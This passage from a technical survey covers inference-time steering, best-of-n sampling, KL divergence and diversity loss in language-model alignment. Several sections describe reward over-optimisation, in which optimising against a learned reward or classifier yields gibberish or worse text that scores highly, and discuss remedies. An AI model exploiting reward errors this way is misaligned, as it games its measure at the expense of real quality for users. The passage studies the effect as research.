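A learned twist can also lower the reward. *LatticeSMC* (2026) tested one on small generators that write a sequence in chunks. Across prompts, the twist explained 90% of the variance in its target value. But resampling compares different beginnings for the same prompt, and among those beginnings the twist's correlation with a much more accurate estimate was −0.04 after the first chunk. It had mostly learned which prompts lead to high rewards, which doesn't help in choosing between continuations. With 32 parallel texts, the twist lowered the reward by 0.05 on the smaller generator and by 0.02 on the larger one, compared with using no learned lookahead. High overall accuracy therefore isn't enough evidence that a prefix scorer can steer generation.

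A bad twist can also make the proposal worse than the original. *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (2026) points out that the Metropolis–Hastings rule still moves samples from such a proposal towards the target. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) avoids the problem by steering with sequential Monte Carlo without trained twists, so it also needs no extra network.

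### What steering costs compared with fine-tuning

Steering adds computation to every token of every text. Fine-tuning takes a lot of computation once, and afterwards generating a text takes as much computation as it did before fine-tuning. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning as a way of moving the computation for finding high-reward texts into the model's weights.

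The 2019 gradient method was slow because it needed several backward passes through the model for each token. It took a few hours to generate 420 short texts, while FUDGE took 15 minutes on the same hardware. Later methods reduce computation by limiting the number of candidate tokens. FUDGE considers only the top 200, and *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) also scores only the base model's most probable tokens.

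The extra computation then depends mostly on the size of the scorer. *SyRuP* (2026), which presents a method for making models follow their system prompts (a developer's standing instructions), reports that generation with a small reward layer took 1.04 times as long per token as with the base model alone. Using a different signal, computed with the base model, took 2.02 times as long, and using both took 2.18 times as long. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes a similar choice for twists, between two network passes per token and a design that needs less computation but has limited capacity. At an overhead of 4%, steering 25 texts adds about as much computation as generating one more, so a developer who needs the control only occasionally may use far less compute than a fine-tuning run would require. At the 118%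 overhead of using both signals, a busy service would soon use more extra compute than fine-tuning would have required.

Steering can also slow generation more than the improvement justifies. *FastGuide* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which fill in the positions of a text over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Reward guidance raised the score by 0.6 to 1.0 points over best-of-n without guidance, but took 3.5 to 4.4 times as long. By reusing earlier computations, FastGuide made guided generation 2.8 to 4.4 times faster and stayed within 0.75 points of the slower version's score. That loss can be about as large as the original gain, so whether guidance is worthwhile for these models depends on the task.

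Steering succeeds on some tasks where fine-tuning fails. Zhou and colleagues used a puzzle in which several paths lead away from a starting point and the model has to write the one that reaches a given goal. In pretraining, the model learns to pick a first step at random and follow that path to its end. With d paths, this is right once in d attempts. REINFORCE and a variant of DPO stayed at or below that level, while Zhou and colleagues' own method and Controlled Decoding were almost always right. The scorer only has to recognise whether a first step leads to the goal, and it can learn this from the base model's random attempts.

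A developer can also combine fine-tuning with steering. Mudgal and colleagues applied their helpfulness scorer, without retraining it, to a model already fine-tuned with DPO. At a total divergence of about 5 from the base model, half from DPO and half from steering, eight candidates per block gave about the same result as 32 candidates with the base model. With four candidates, steering the DPO model in blocks did no better than generating four finished replies from it and keeping the best.

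## Choosing the best of several samples

Best-of-n draws n complete texts from the base model, scores each one and returns the text with the highest score, breaking ties at random. It needs neither fine-tuning nor a scorer for unfinished texts. In controlled generation this is called reranking, and the score usually comes from an attribute classifier. In RLHF the score comes from the reward model, and best-of-n is an alternative to PPO. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) cites several comparisons in which best-of-n achieved a better trade-off between win rate and divergence than reinforcement learning did. Its drawback is that the model must generate n texts for every one that the user sees.

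In the four-sentence example, best-of-4 returns a complaint only if all four draws are complaints. This happens with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%, so 59% of the output is praise.

### The divergence from the base model

Papers that plot reward against divergence usually calculate the divergence of best-of-n from a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami and colleagues prove that this is only an upper bound. To see why, we can place all possible texts on the line from 0 to 1 in order of increasing reward, giving each an interval as wide as its base probability. Texts with equal rewards share an interval. Drawing from the base model then amounts to picking a point uniformly at random, and best-of-n amounts to picking n points and keeping the largest.

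The largest point lies below v with probability vⁿ, so its density is n · vⁿ⁻¹. The divergence of this density from the uniform one is

∫ n · vⁿ⁻¹ · log(n · vⁿ⁻¹) dv = log n + (n − 1) · ∫ n · vⁿ⁻¹ · log v dv = log n − (n − 1)/n

where the integrals run from 0 to 1 and the last one equals −1/n. This is the formula, but it measures the divergence between points, and the user sees only a text. Two points in the same interval lead to the same output, and merging outcomes can lower a KL divergence but never raise it.

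In the soup example, the complaints occupy the line from 0 to 0.8 and the praise occupies the rest. For n = 4 the formula gives 0.636. The actual divergence is

0.59 · log(0.59/0.20) + 0.41 · log(0.41/0.80) = 0.365

The missing 0.271 comes from the position of the winning point within its interval, which has no effect on the text.

Suppose no two texts have the same reward. Let F(x) be the probability that a text from the base model scores at most r(x), and F⁻(x) the probability that it scores strictly less. Best-of-n then returns x with probability F(x)ⁿ − F⁻(x)ⁿ, which is at most n times the base probability of x.

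Beirami and colleagues show that, without ties, the formula exceeds the true divergence by at most 2n(n − 1) times the sum of the squared base probabilities. The error is therefore negligible for long replies, because each possible reply is very improbable. It can be large for a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", which has few plausible answers. For a yes-or-no attribute with base frequency f, the true divergence never exceeds log(1/f), while the formula grows without limit as n increases. Plots based on the formula can therefore make best-of-n look less efficient than it is, but never more efficient.

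### Yes-or-no rewards

When the reward is 0 or 1, best-of-n samples exactly from a distribution of the form p*. If at least one draw has the attribute, the program returns one of those draws at random, so the returned text follows the base model's distribution over texts with the attribute. If no draw has it, the returned text follows the base model's distribution over texts without it. Best-of-4 therefore multiplies the probability of each praise sentence by 2.95 and that of each complaint by 0.51.

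The KL-penalised optimum multiplies the praise sentences by a factor exp(1/β) larger than the factor for the complaints. Setting this equal to the ratio produced by best-of-n gives

exp(1/β) = [1 − (1 − f)ⁿ] / [f · (1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹]

For f = 0.2 and n = 4 the right-hand side is 5.77, so β is 0.57.

| n | Share of praise | Equivalent β | True KL | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 1.23 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
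| 4 | 59% | 0.57 | 0.365 | 0.636 |
| 8 | 83% | 0.33 | 0.92 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 97% | 0.20 | 1.44 | 1.84 |
| 64 | almost 100% | 0.06 | 1.61 | 3.17 |

No policy can produce more praise at the same divergence. Using the formula would lead to the opposite conclusion, because it gives a divergence of 0.636, and the optimum at that divergence produces about 72% praise.

When an attribute is so rare that n is much smaller than 1/f, best-of-n only multiplies its frequency by about n. The word "Wikileaks" appears in 0.008% of GPT-2's texts, so even with best-of-1,000, the chosen text would include it only about 8% of the time. Fine-tuning can increase the frequency further because each update makes the attribute more likely to appear in later samples.

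A program can also keep drawing until a text passes, a method called rewind-and-repeat by Beirami and colleagues. When the test is for praise, this takes five draws on average and samples from the base model restricted to C and D, which is the limit of p* as β approaches 0. Beirami and colleagues conclude that rewind-and-repeat raises the reward more than best-of-n for the same amount of computation, but that best-of-n offers a better trade-off between win rate and divergence.

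### Graded rewards

Best-of-n no longer matches p* when rewards have more than two levels, because it uses only their order. Suppose D ("The soup was a joy.") scores 1.01 and C ("The soup was good.") scores 1. Best-of-4 returns D whenever it is among the four draws, which happens 18.5% of the time, and returns C 40.5% of the time. Compared with the base model, D is 3.71 times as common, C 2.70 times, and the complaints 0.51 times.

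Under p*, the logarithm of such a factor rises in proportion to the reward. The step from the complaints to C would require a β of 0.60, and the step from C to D would require a β of 0.03, so no single value fits both. If D scored 100 instead of 1.01, best-of-4 would behave the same, but p* with either β would almost always produce D.

When rewards are so finely graded that ties never occur, best-of-n multiplies the base model's density by n · F(x)ⁿ⁻¹. This has the form exp(r(x)/β), apart from a constant, only if

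r(x) = b + β · (n − 1) · log F(x)

where b is the highest possible reward. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that this is the only exact match without ties. It requires the distance below the maximum reward to follow an exponential distribution, and nothing about a learned reward guarantees that.

Two different distributions can still have nearly the same win rate against the base model. Beirami and colleagues give an example with three outcomes, from worst to best, whose base probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Best-of-4 changes these to 0.01, 0.65 and 0.34, which gives a win rate of 71.7%. The policy with the highest win rate at the same KL divergence from the base model has probabilities of 0.04, 0.55 and 0.41, and its win rate is 72.4%.

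### Long texts

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which best-of-n approaches the KL-constrained optimum. The conditions are that the model draws every token independently from the same distribution, the reward is a sum of scores for the individual tokens, and n grows as exp(δ · m), where m is the output length and δ is fixed. Both methods then have a KL divergence from the base model of at most δ · m.

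Their proof starts from a useful general fact. If a policy moves no further from the base model than p* does, and its expected reward is lower by ε, then

KL(π‖p*) ≤ ε/β

This follows from the identity J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖p*), because the policy's penalised reward is at most ε below the maximum. So we only need to show that best-of-n earns nearly the optimal reward. The base model produces a text as good as the best of exp(δ · m) texts about once in exp(δ · m) attempts. For long texts, by far the most likely way to reach such a high total reward is for the tokens to occur with about the frequencies they have under p*.

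The theorem shows that KL(best-of-n‖p*) divided by the text length m approaches 0. The divergence for the whole text can still grow, as long as it grows more slowly than m. The required n can also be too large to be practical. At δ = 0.11, a text of 10 tokens needs three samples, and one of 100 tokens needs about 60,000.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, with a reward that is the sum of local scores. A reward for the text as a whole, such as a judgement of whether an argument is sound, doesn't meet this condition. Yang and colleagues also tested randomly generated distributions and rewards with more than 1,000 outcomes, and the divergence between the two methods never exceeded 0.01 for n up to 1,000. This suggests the methods are often close outside the theorem's conditions, though random rewards may differ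 from learned ones.

### When a higher score means worse text

All these results concern the measured reward. If that reward is only an estimate of quality, drawing more samples also makes it more likely that the chosen sample is one whose quality the reward overestimates.

Suppose that one text in 1,000 from the soup model is gibberish, and that a classifier mistakenly scores it slightly above genuine praise. Another 20% of texts are praise and the remaining 79.9% are complaints. Best-of-n returns praise if at least one draw is praise and none is gibberish:

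| n | 1 | 4 | 16 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 20% | 59% | 96% | 90% | 37% |
| Gibberish | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 10% | 63% |

The average classifier score rises throughout, while the share of real praise rises and then falls.

The classic measurements of this effect are in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of tests required, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies. At each stage, they could score the result with the gold model.

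They described the gold score as a function of d, the square root of KL(π‖π₀), measured from a starting score of 0:

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b are fitted separately for each method. Roughly, a describes the initial gain and b the later decline. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. With reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting value at e², or about 7.4, times the divergence at the peak, so the decline is more gradual. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions were correct up to n = 60,000.

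Larger proxy models gave a smaller b for both methods. Training on more comparisons generally helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence.

Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. One reason is that training can change a policy in ways that increase the divergence without affecting the reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak gold score. The same divergence can therefore mean very different amounts of optimisation under the two methods.

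Surprisingly, the KL penalty in these runs raised the proxy score at a given divergence but left the gold score the same, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings, and they used PPO without a penalty in all their other runs.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to texts outside the proxy's training range. For example, a proxy trained on data in which longer answers were better may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when they are already too long. Random errors alone wouldn't explain the fall, because if the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a higher proxy score would always raise the gold score, only by less than expected.

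DPO and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model, show the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality and found that the reinforcement-learning curve fitted them well. A quadratic in d, the best-of-n form, fitted about equally well, so those data don't distinguish the two shapes.

### How much optimisation the data can support

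Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy with divergence K, trained on M comparisons, can improve average quality by at most

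σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. They also construct a set of comparisons and a policy that come within a constant factor of this limit.

While K is smaller than the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, the limit follows the square-root law. Once K exceeds that logarithm, moving further from the base model can't raise the limit and risks over-optimisation. For best-of-n, K is about log n, so the largest useful n grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. The returns from additional data diminish rapidly, so going from 1,000 relevant comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 40%.

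Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variance for both best-of-n and reweighting by exp(r/β). As in the 2022 study, a reward model replaced people, so the results don't reflect the errors people make.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty can fail more completely when extreme errors are too common. A reward has a heavy tail if the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, with such a reward, some policy has an arbitrarily high expected reward and an arbitrarily small divergence from the base model.

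Suppose that the base model's texts score above t with probability 1/t³. A policy could imitate the base model 99% of the time and produce texts that score above 1,000 the other 1% of the time, whereas the base model produces such texts once in a billion. This would raise the expected reward by about 15 at a divergence of 0.15. If the policy instead produced texts that score above a million, once in 100,000 texts, the gain would be about the same at a divergence of only 0.0003. If the extreme scores are errors, true quality hardly changes in either case.

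With a light tail, the same method requires a large divergence. For example, if the probability of a score above t were exp(−t), producing scores above 1,000 in 1% of texts would require a divergence of about 10.

The problem also appears in the formula for p*, whose normalising constant Z is the average of exp(r(x)/β) over the base model's texts. For a heavy-tailed reward, this average is infinite at every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum and p* doesn't exist. A real model with a length limit can produce only finitely many texts, so Z is finite, but a few extreme errors can still dominate it.

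Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then lowering β raises expected quality without limit. They examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case on random strings. A search for texts with extreme scores found only modest gains. Using the best of these texts 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by about 0.02 at a divergence of 13.

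Heavy tails could therefore cause failure, but they probably didn't cause the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors there weren't independent of quality, and that features earning undeserved reward also made the text worse. They can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

Best-of-n is partly protected because it makes a text at most n times as likely as before, though this protection weakens as n grows. At n = 1,000, a one-in-a-billion text still appears less than once in a million outputs. Kwa and colleagues also studied accepting only texts that score above a threshold, which is similar to best-of-n with many samples. If the errors are independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, raising the threshold eventually returns average quality to the base model's level, because errors account for the high scores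 of nearly all accepted texts.

### Remedies for best-of-n

The simplest remedy is to choose n carefully. In the gibberish example, 16 samples are much better than 1,000. Whether this is enough depends on the measure of success. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes a 2025 analysis in which Huang and colleagues assumed that the reward model has a small mean squared error on the base model's texts. Under that assumption, best-of-n doesn't achieve the best possible expected quality, but a variant that penalises texts the base model rarely produces does. In experiments, however, plain best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly performed better than the variant or needed fewer samples.

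Sriraman and Block argue that squared error is the wrong test of a reward model, since multiplying all rewards by 10 changes the error but not the text that best-of-n selects. They assume that the reward model usually ranks pairs of texts from the base model correctly, and they measure success by the win rate. Under these assumptions, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal. It still over-optimises if n is too large, so they add a penalty on output whose probability exceeds a fixed multiple of its probability under the base model. They prove that this version doesn't get worse as n grows. The result is useful when a developer can't measure true quality and so can't tell which n is best, though the penalty also needs tuning.

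Other remedies change the reward. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) combine several reward models and calibrate their weights. They report that this makes the result more robust without lowering its performance. Capping the reward can also help. In the gibberish example, a cap at the score of genuine praise would give the two equal scores, and the share of gibberish would level off at 0.5% however many samples the program drew.

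*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tested a cap on the reward for each token in ARGS, a decoding method that uses a reward model to choose each token. At a low reward strength (1/β = 0.5), ARGS showed no sign of over-optimisation. At higher strengths without the cap, the average reward kept rising, but the share of comparisons that GPT-4 judged a win or a tie fell below 40%. A sufficiently tight cap prevented this.

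### Are attribute classifiers exploited in the same way?

An attribute classifier is also a learned model, and controlled generation methods exploit its errors. Without a term for the base model, the policy of Ziegler and colleagues and the gradient method of Dathathri and colleagues both produced nonsense that the classifier rated highly. Mix and Match scored far higher with its own classifier than with an outside one.

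This evidence is weaker than the evidence for reward models. The Mix and Match figures come from a single control strength, and part of the gap could come from ordinary disagreement between classifiers. None of these cases tracks true success as optimisation increases, which is how the rise and fall was found for reward models. Gao and colleagues included classifiers in their definition of the problem but left steering with them to future work. The ARGS experiment comes closer because it varies the steering strength, but it uses a reward model rather than a classifier.

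The risk also depends on how a method uses the classifier's output. Suppose the classifier gives gibberish a 99.9% probability of being praise, genuine praise 98% and complaints 2%. Conditioning by Bayes' rule increases gibberish by only 2% relative to genuine praise, and gibberish makes up about 0.5% of the output. Using the log odds as the reward with β = 1 favours gibberish over genuine praise by a further factor of 20. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so with enough samples it returns gibberish almost every time.

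A probability can't exceed 1, so a classifier that supplies probabilities as rewards can't cause the heavy-tailed failure. It can still cause ordinary over-optimisation if it wrongly ranks the samples it scores highest. Checking for this requires scoring samples at several values of n or strengths of control with a measure that the method didn't optimise, such as human ratings or an independent classifier.

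## Which divergence is minimised, and what happens to diversity

Over-optimisation comes from errors in the reward, but a model can lose variety even when the reward is exact. Developers now train many models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a computer checks the output, such as a formal proof or the final answer to a calculation. This training makes a single attempt more likely to succeed. But given hundreds of attempts, the trained model may solve fewer problems than its base model, because its attempts resemble one another.

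In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) treat the loss of diversity as a problem of controlled generation. Their target is the base model restricted to correct answers, and they argue that reinforcement learning loses diversity because it fits the model to this target with the wrong divergence. Other researchers blame the target itself, or the practice of maximising expected reward.

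### A verifier as a filter

The test case is Lean, a proof assistant that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. Let v(x) be 1 if Lean accepts the proof x and 0 if it doesn't. For each theorem, the target is

p(x) = π₀(x) · v(x) / Z

where Z is the share of the base model's attempts that succeed. This is the hard filter that GDC uses for pointwise constraints. It removes wrong proofs and leaves the correct ones in their old proportions.

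The KL-penalised target p* approaches this filter as β goes to 0, and Kruszewski and colleagues calculate how closely. With v as the reward, the share of wrong proofs under p* is

(1 − Z) / (Z · exp(1/β) + 1 − Z)

The correct proofs have the same relative proportions in both distributions, so the share of wrong proofs under p* measures the whole difference between them. This share shrinks to 0 as β approaches 0, because exp(1/β) grows without limit, but how quickly depends on the theorem. At β = 0.1, exp(1/β) is about 22,000. If the base model proves a theorem in 1% of attempts, only 0.4% of the proofs under p* are wrong, but if it succeeds once in a million attempts, 98% are wrong.

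### Reverse-KL and forward-KL fits

A policy that can't match its target exactly has to miss it somewhere, and the divergence determines where. Suppose texts lie along a line. The target has two equal peaks, which are bell curves centred at −3 and 3 with a standard deviation of 1. The policy can only form a single bell curve. It could settle on one of the peaks, or it could spread out over both with a standard deviation of 3.16:

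| Policy | Forward KL(p‖π) | Reverse KL(π‖p) |
|---|---|---|
| narrow, on one peak | 8.3 | 0.69 |
| broad, over both | 0.46 | 0.94 |

The forward KL averages over samples from the target, half of which come from the peak that the narrow policy almost never produces. It is therefore lower for the broad policy, even though 25% of that policy's output falls between −1 and 1, where the target has only 2%. The reverse KL averages over the policy's own samples. The target gives each of the narrow policy's samples about half the probability that the policy gives it, so dropping one peak adds only log 2, or 0.69, to the divergence. Researchers call the forward KL mass-covering and the reverse KL mode-seeking. In the Lean case, the peaks would be different ways of proving a theorem, and the gap between them would consist of wrong proofs.

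A hard filter gives wrong proofs zero probability under the target, so the reverse KL is infinite if the policy gives any of them positive probability, as real networks always do. *MaD-RL* (2026), which trains models to match known distributions, avoids the same problem by giving every outcome a small probability under the target. A KL penalty with a positive β also avoids it, because p* gives some probability to every text the base model can produce.

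The example depends on the policy having a single peak. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) repeated it with a policy that could set the probability of each outcome separately. Minimising either divergence then produced the two-peaked target, because each divergence is 0 only when the policy equals the target. A language model can represent many peaks, so it is closer to this flexible policy than to a single bell curve. The direction of the KL divergence matters only to the extent that the network is too limited to match the target or training ends too early.

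### From f-DPG to α-DPG

GDC fits its target with the forward KL. In 2023, Go and colleagues generalised its training algorithm to a large family of divergences and called the result f-DPG. An f-divergence has the form

D(π, p) = Σ p(x) · f(π(x)/p(x))

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, and an extra term covers texts that the target excludes. Differentiating gives a policy gradient in which each sampled text has the pseudo-reward

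−f′(π(x)/p(x))

Different choices of f give the reverse KL, the forward KL and other divergences, so one program can use any of them.

Kruszewski and colleagues chose the α-divergences, which run from the forward KL at α = 0 to the reverse KL as α approaches 1. They named their method α-DPG. Apart from a constant factor, its pseudo-reward is

(p(x)/π(x))^(1−α) − 1

A wrong proof has p(x) = 0 and always scores −1. The score of a correct proof depends on how its probability under the policy compares with its probability under the target:

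| α | Wrong | Correct, 10 times too rare | Correct, as common as it should be | Correct, 10 times too common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.16 | 0 | −0.68 |
| 0.9 | −1 | 0.26 | 0 | −0.21 |
| 0.999 | −1 | 0.002 | 0 | −0.002 |

At low α, the algorithm strongly encourages correct proofs that have become too rare. At α = 0.999, it treats all correct proofs almost alike, so training is almost the same as maximising a reward of 1 for correct proofs and 0 for wrong ones. Kruszewski and colleagues also prove that if two policies differ in how often they are correct, the α-divergence favours the more accurate one when α is close enough to 1, however little variety that policy has.

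They illustrate the change of preference with three possible outputs. The verifier accepts the first and third, and the target gives each of those two a probability of 0.5. One policy produces all three outputs about equally often, and another produces them with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. At α = 0, the first policy has the lower divergence (0.42 compared with 0.57), although about a third of its output is wrong. At α = 0.5, the second policy has the lower divergence (0.58 compared with 0.75).

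Computing the pseudo-reward requires Z for each theorem, which the program estimates from the four proofs it samples at each step. Precomputing Z from 128 base-model samples brought no clear benefit. At low α, very rare correct proofs can have enormous pseudo-rewards, so the researchers capped pseudo-rewards at 10. Without the cap, training was unstable for α of about 0.5 or less.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which is supervised training on correct proofs sampled from the base model, also minimises KL(p‖π). But it uses a fixed pool of samples, which the model can memorise, whereas DPG keeps drawing new ones.

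### The Lean experiment

The base model was DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned to write Lean proofs. Kruszewski and colleagues used 10,000 problems known to be solvable and held back 200 of them for testing. Each training run had 200 steps, with 512 proofs per step.

The evaluation used pass@1, the average share of attempts that succeed, and pass@256, the share of problems solved in at least one of 256 attempts. The baselines included GRPO with and without a KL penalty, and two methods designed to preserve variety. One, pass@k training, rewards success by a group of attempts instead of by each attempt alone. The other gives a bonus to correct proofs to which the policy assigns low probability.

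| Method | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| Pass@k training | 55.9% | 87.5% |
| Bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.1% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

GRPO without a penalty did much better than the base model on a single attempt, but the base model overtook it at about 16 attempts. As α rose, α-DPG moved from high coverage to high accuracy, and at 0.999 its results were close to GRPO's. The GRPO model's proofs also used a narrower range of known theorems, with an entropy of 2.60, compared with 4.14 for the base model and 3.87 for α-DPG at α = 0.25. For one test problem, the GRPO model wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts.

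With 200 test problems, half a percentage point of pass@256 is a single problem. GRPO's loss of 11 problems is substantial, but the best α-DPG model solved only four more problems than the base model and two more than pass@k training. Pass@256 also varies unevenly with α, from 86.0% at α = 0.96 to 81.5% at 0.97. The results therefore support a trade-off between accuracy and coverage more strongly than any particular ranking of the top models. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one base model and one task.

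The run with a KL penalty complicates their explanation. By their derivation, GRPO with a penalty performs a reverse-KL fit, yet at β = 0.1 its results nearly matched those of the forward-KL fit at α = 0. The GRPO run solved 87.0% of problems within 256 attempts, more than the base model. So a reverse-KL fit doesn't have to reduce coverage, at least under a fairly strong penalty. Training also ended far from the optimum. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would succeed in over 99% of attempts even on a problem that the base model solves only 1% of the time, whereas the trained model succeeded in 61% of attempts on average.

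Kruszewski and colleagues don't claim to know why the choice of divergence affects diversity. A network with limited capacity may have different optima under different divergences, or the divergences may lead training along different paths. The researchers suggest raising α gradually during training. If the final model kept more diversity than one trained at high α throughout, the path would matter; otherwise, the difference would lie in the optima.

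### The penalty and the fit

Papers on lost variety often discuss forward and reverse KL without saying which distributions they compare. The two terms apply both to the penalty, which compares the policy with the base model, and to the fit, which compares it with the target:

| | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | KL(π‖π₀) | KL(π₀‖π) |
| Fit | KL(π‖p*) | KL(p*‖π) |

Changing the divergence used as the penalty changes the target distribution, whereas changing the divergence used to fit the policy to a given target affects how an imperfect policy differs from that target. Maximising reward with a reverse-KL penalty amounts to a reverse-KL fit to p*. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the gradient of the reward objective with a forward-KL penalty is not, in general, that of a forward-KL fit to any fixed target, so training with this penalty doesn't automatically have the mass-covering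 behaviour of such a fit.

A forward-KL penalty gives the optimum that Tang and Munos derived for GRPO's modified estimate. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that a reverse-KL penalty has the same optimum if the developer first applies a transformation to the rewards that stretches differences near the top of the scale. With a 0-or-1 reward, this transformation is equivalent to changing β. In the soup example, a forward penalty with β = 0.1 has the same optimum as a reverse penalty with β = 0.26. Both leave "The soup was good." three times as common as "The soup was a joy."

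Experiments on the direction of the penalty disagree, partly because they use different reference models. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL penalties towards the base model when training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics. The reverse penalty worked better, which the paper says is probably because the forward penalty kept entropy higher than is useful for mathematical reasoning. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), the forward penalty did much better, but it compared the policy with a modified copy of itself. The copy was only a rough guide, so letting the policy depart from it helped. Neither experiment tests whether a forward-KL fit to p* would preserve variety.

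### When the target itself is narrow

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that even perfect training would often lose variety, because p* itself concentrates on a single kind of answer. The target depends exponentially on differences in reward, divided by β. If two answers are equally likely under the base model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.01 the better-scoring answer becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable as the other. At β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, the factor is about 10⁴³. A reward model will almost always score two good poems at least slightly differently, so with a small β the target contains practically only the higher-scoring one, and training that matches the target more closely loses more variety.

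*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that the penalised objective has a unique optimum that gives every possible output a positive probability, and concludes that the policy can't collapse. This is true in the strict sense that no output's probability falls to zero, but users would never see an output with a probability of 10⁻⁴³.

With a 0-or-1 reward, all correct answers have the same reward, so the target keeps their proportions from the base model at every β. A correct answer that was 15 times rarer than another stays 15 times rarer. The target therefore has the same variety among correct answers as the base model, which can't explain why a trained model has less, although GX-Chen and colleagues regard these fixed proportions as another cause of lost variety.

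One of their experiments shows the difference. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to produce either 1 or 2 at random and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With β from 0.001 to 0.03, all but one run ended up producing only one number. In most of these runs it was 1, which the base model preferred, and in the rest it was 2, which reversed that preference. The target keeps both numbers in the base model's proportions, so the collapse must have come from training.

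Their remedy, called MARA, changes the reward so that all good answers are equally probable under the target. It picks the good answer z that the base model finds most likely, and gives every good answer x the reward

r(z) + β · (log π₀(z) − log π₀(x))

In the soup example at β = 0.5, the reward for "The soup was a joy." rises from 1 to 1.55. Each of the two praise sentences then has a 37% probability under the target distribution. In the number task, many runs with MARA produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

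GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended questions with a learned reward. A second reward model, not used in training, gave the two versions of MARA average scores of 1.45 and 1.60, compared with 1.32 for GRPO. The average number of distinct kinds of answer rose from 3.96 with GRPO to 4.14 and 4.62 with MARA. The standard error was about 0.25, so the evidence for more variety is weaker than for better answers. On two drug-discovery tasks, MARA found about 4% to 12% more high-scoring molecules, but the results varied considerably between runs.

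Equal probability for all good answers isn't always desirable. A correct proof is still correct with a pointless extra step, and there are far more clumsy proofs like this than neat ones. A policy that reached MARA's target exactly would therefore write mostly clumsy proofs. In practice, training only uses proofs that the policy samples, which limits the effect. With a learned reward, equalising the probabilities also weakens the protection against over-optimisation, because an improbable text that the reward model overrates can become as common as a normal good one.

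### The pull of expected reward

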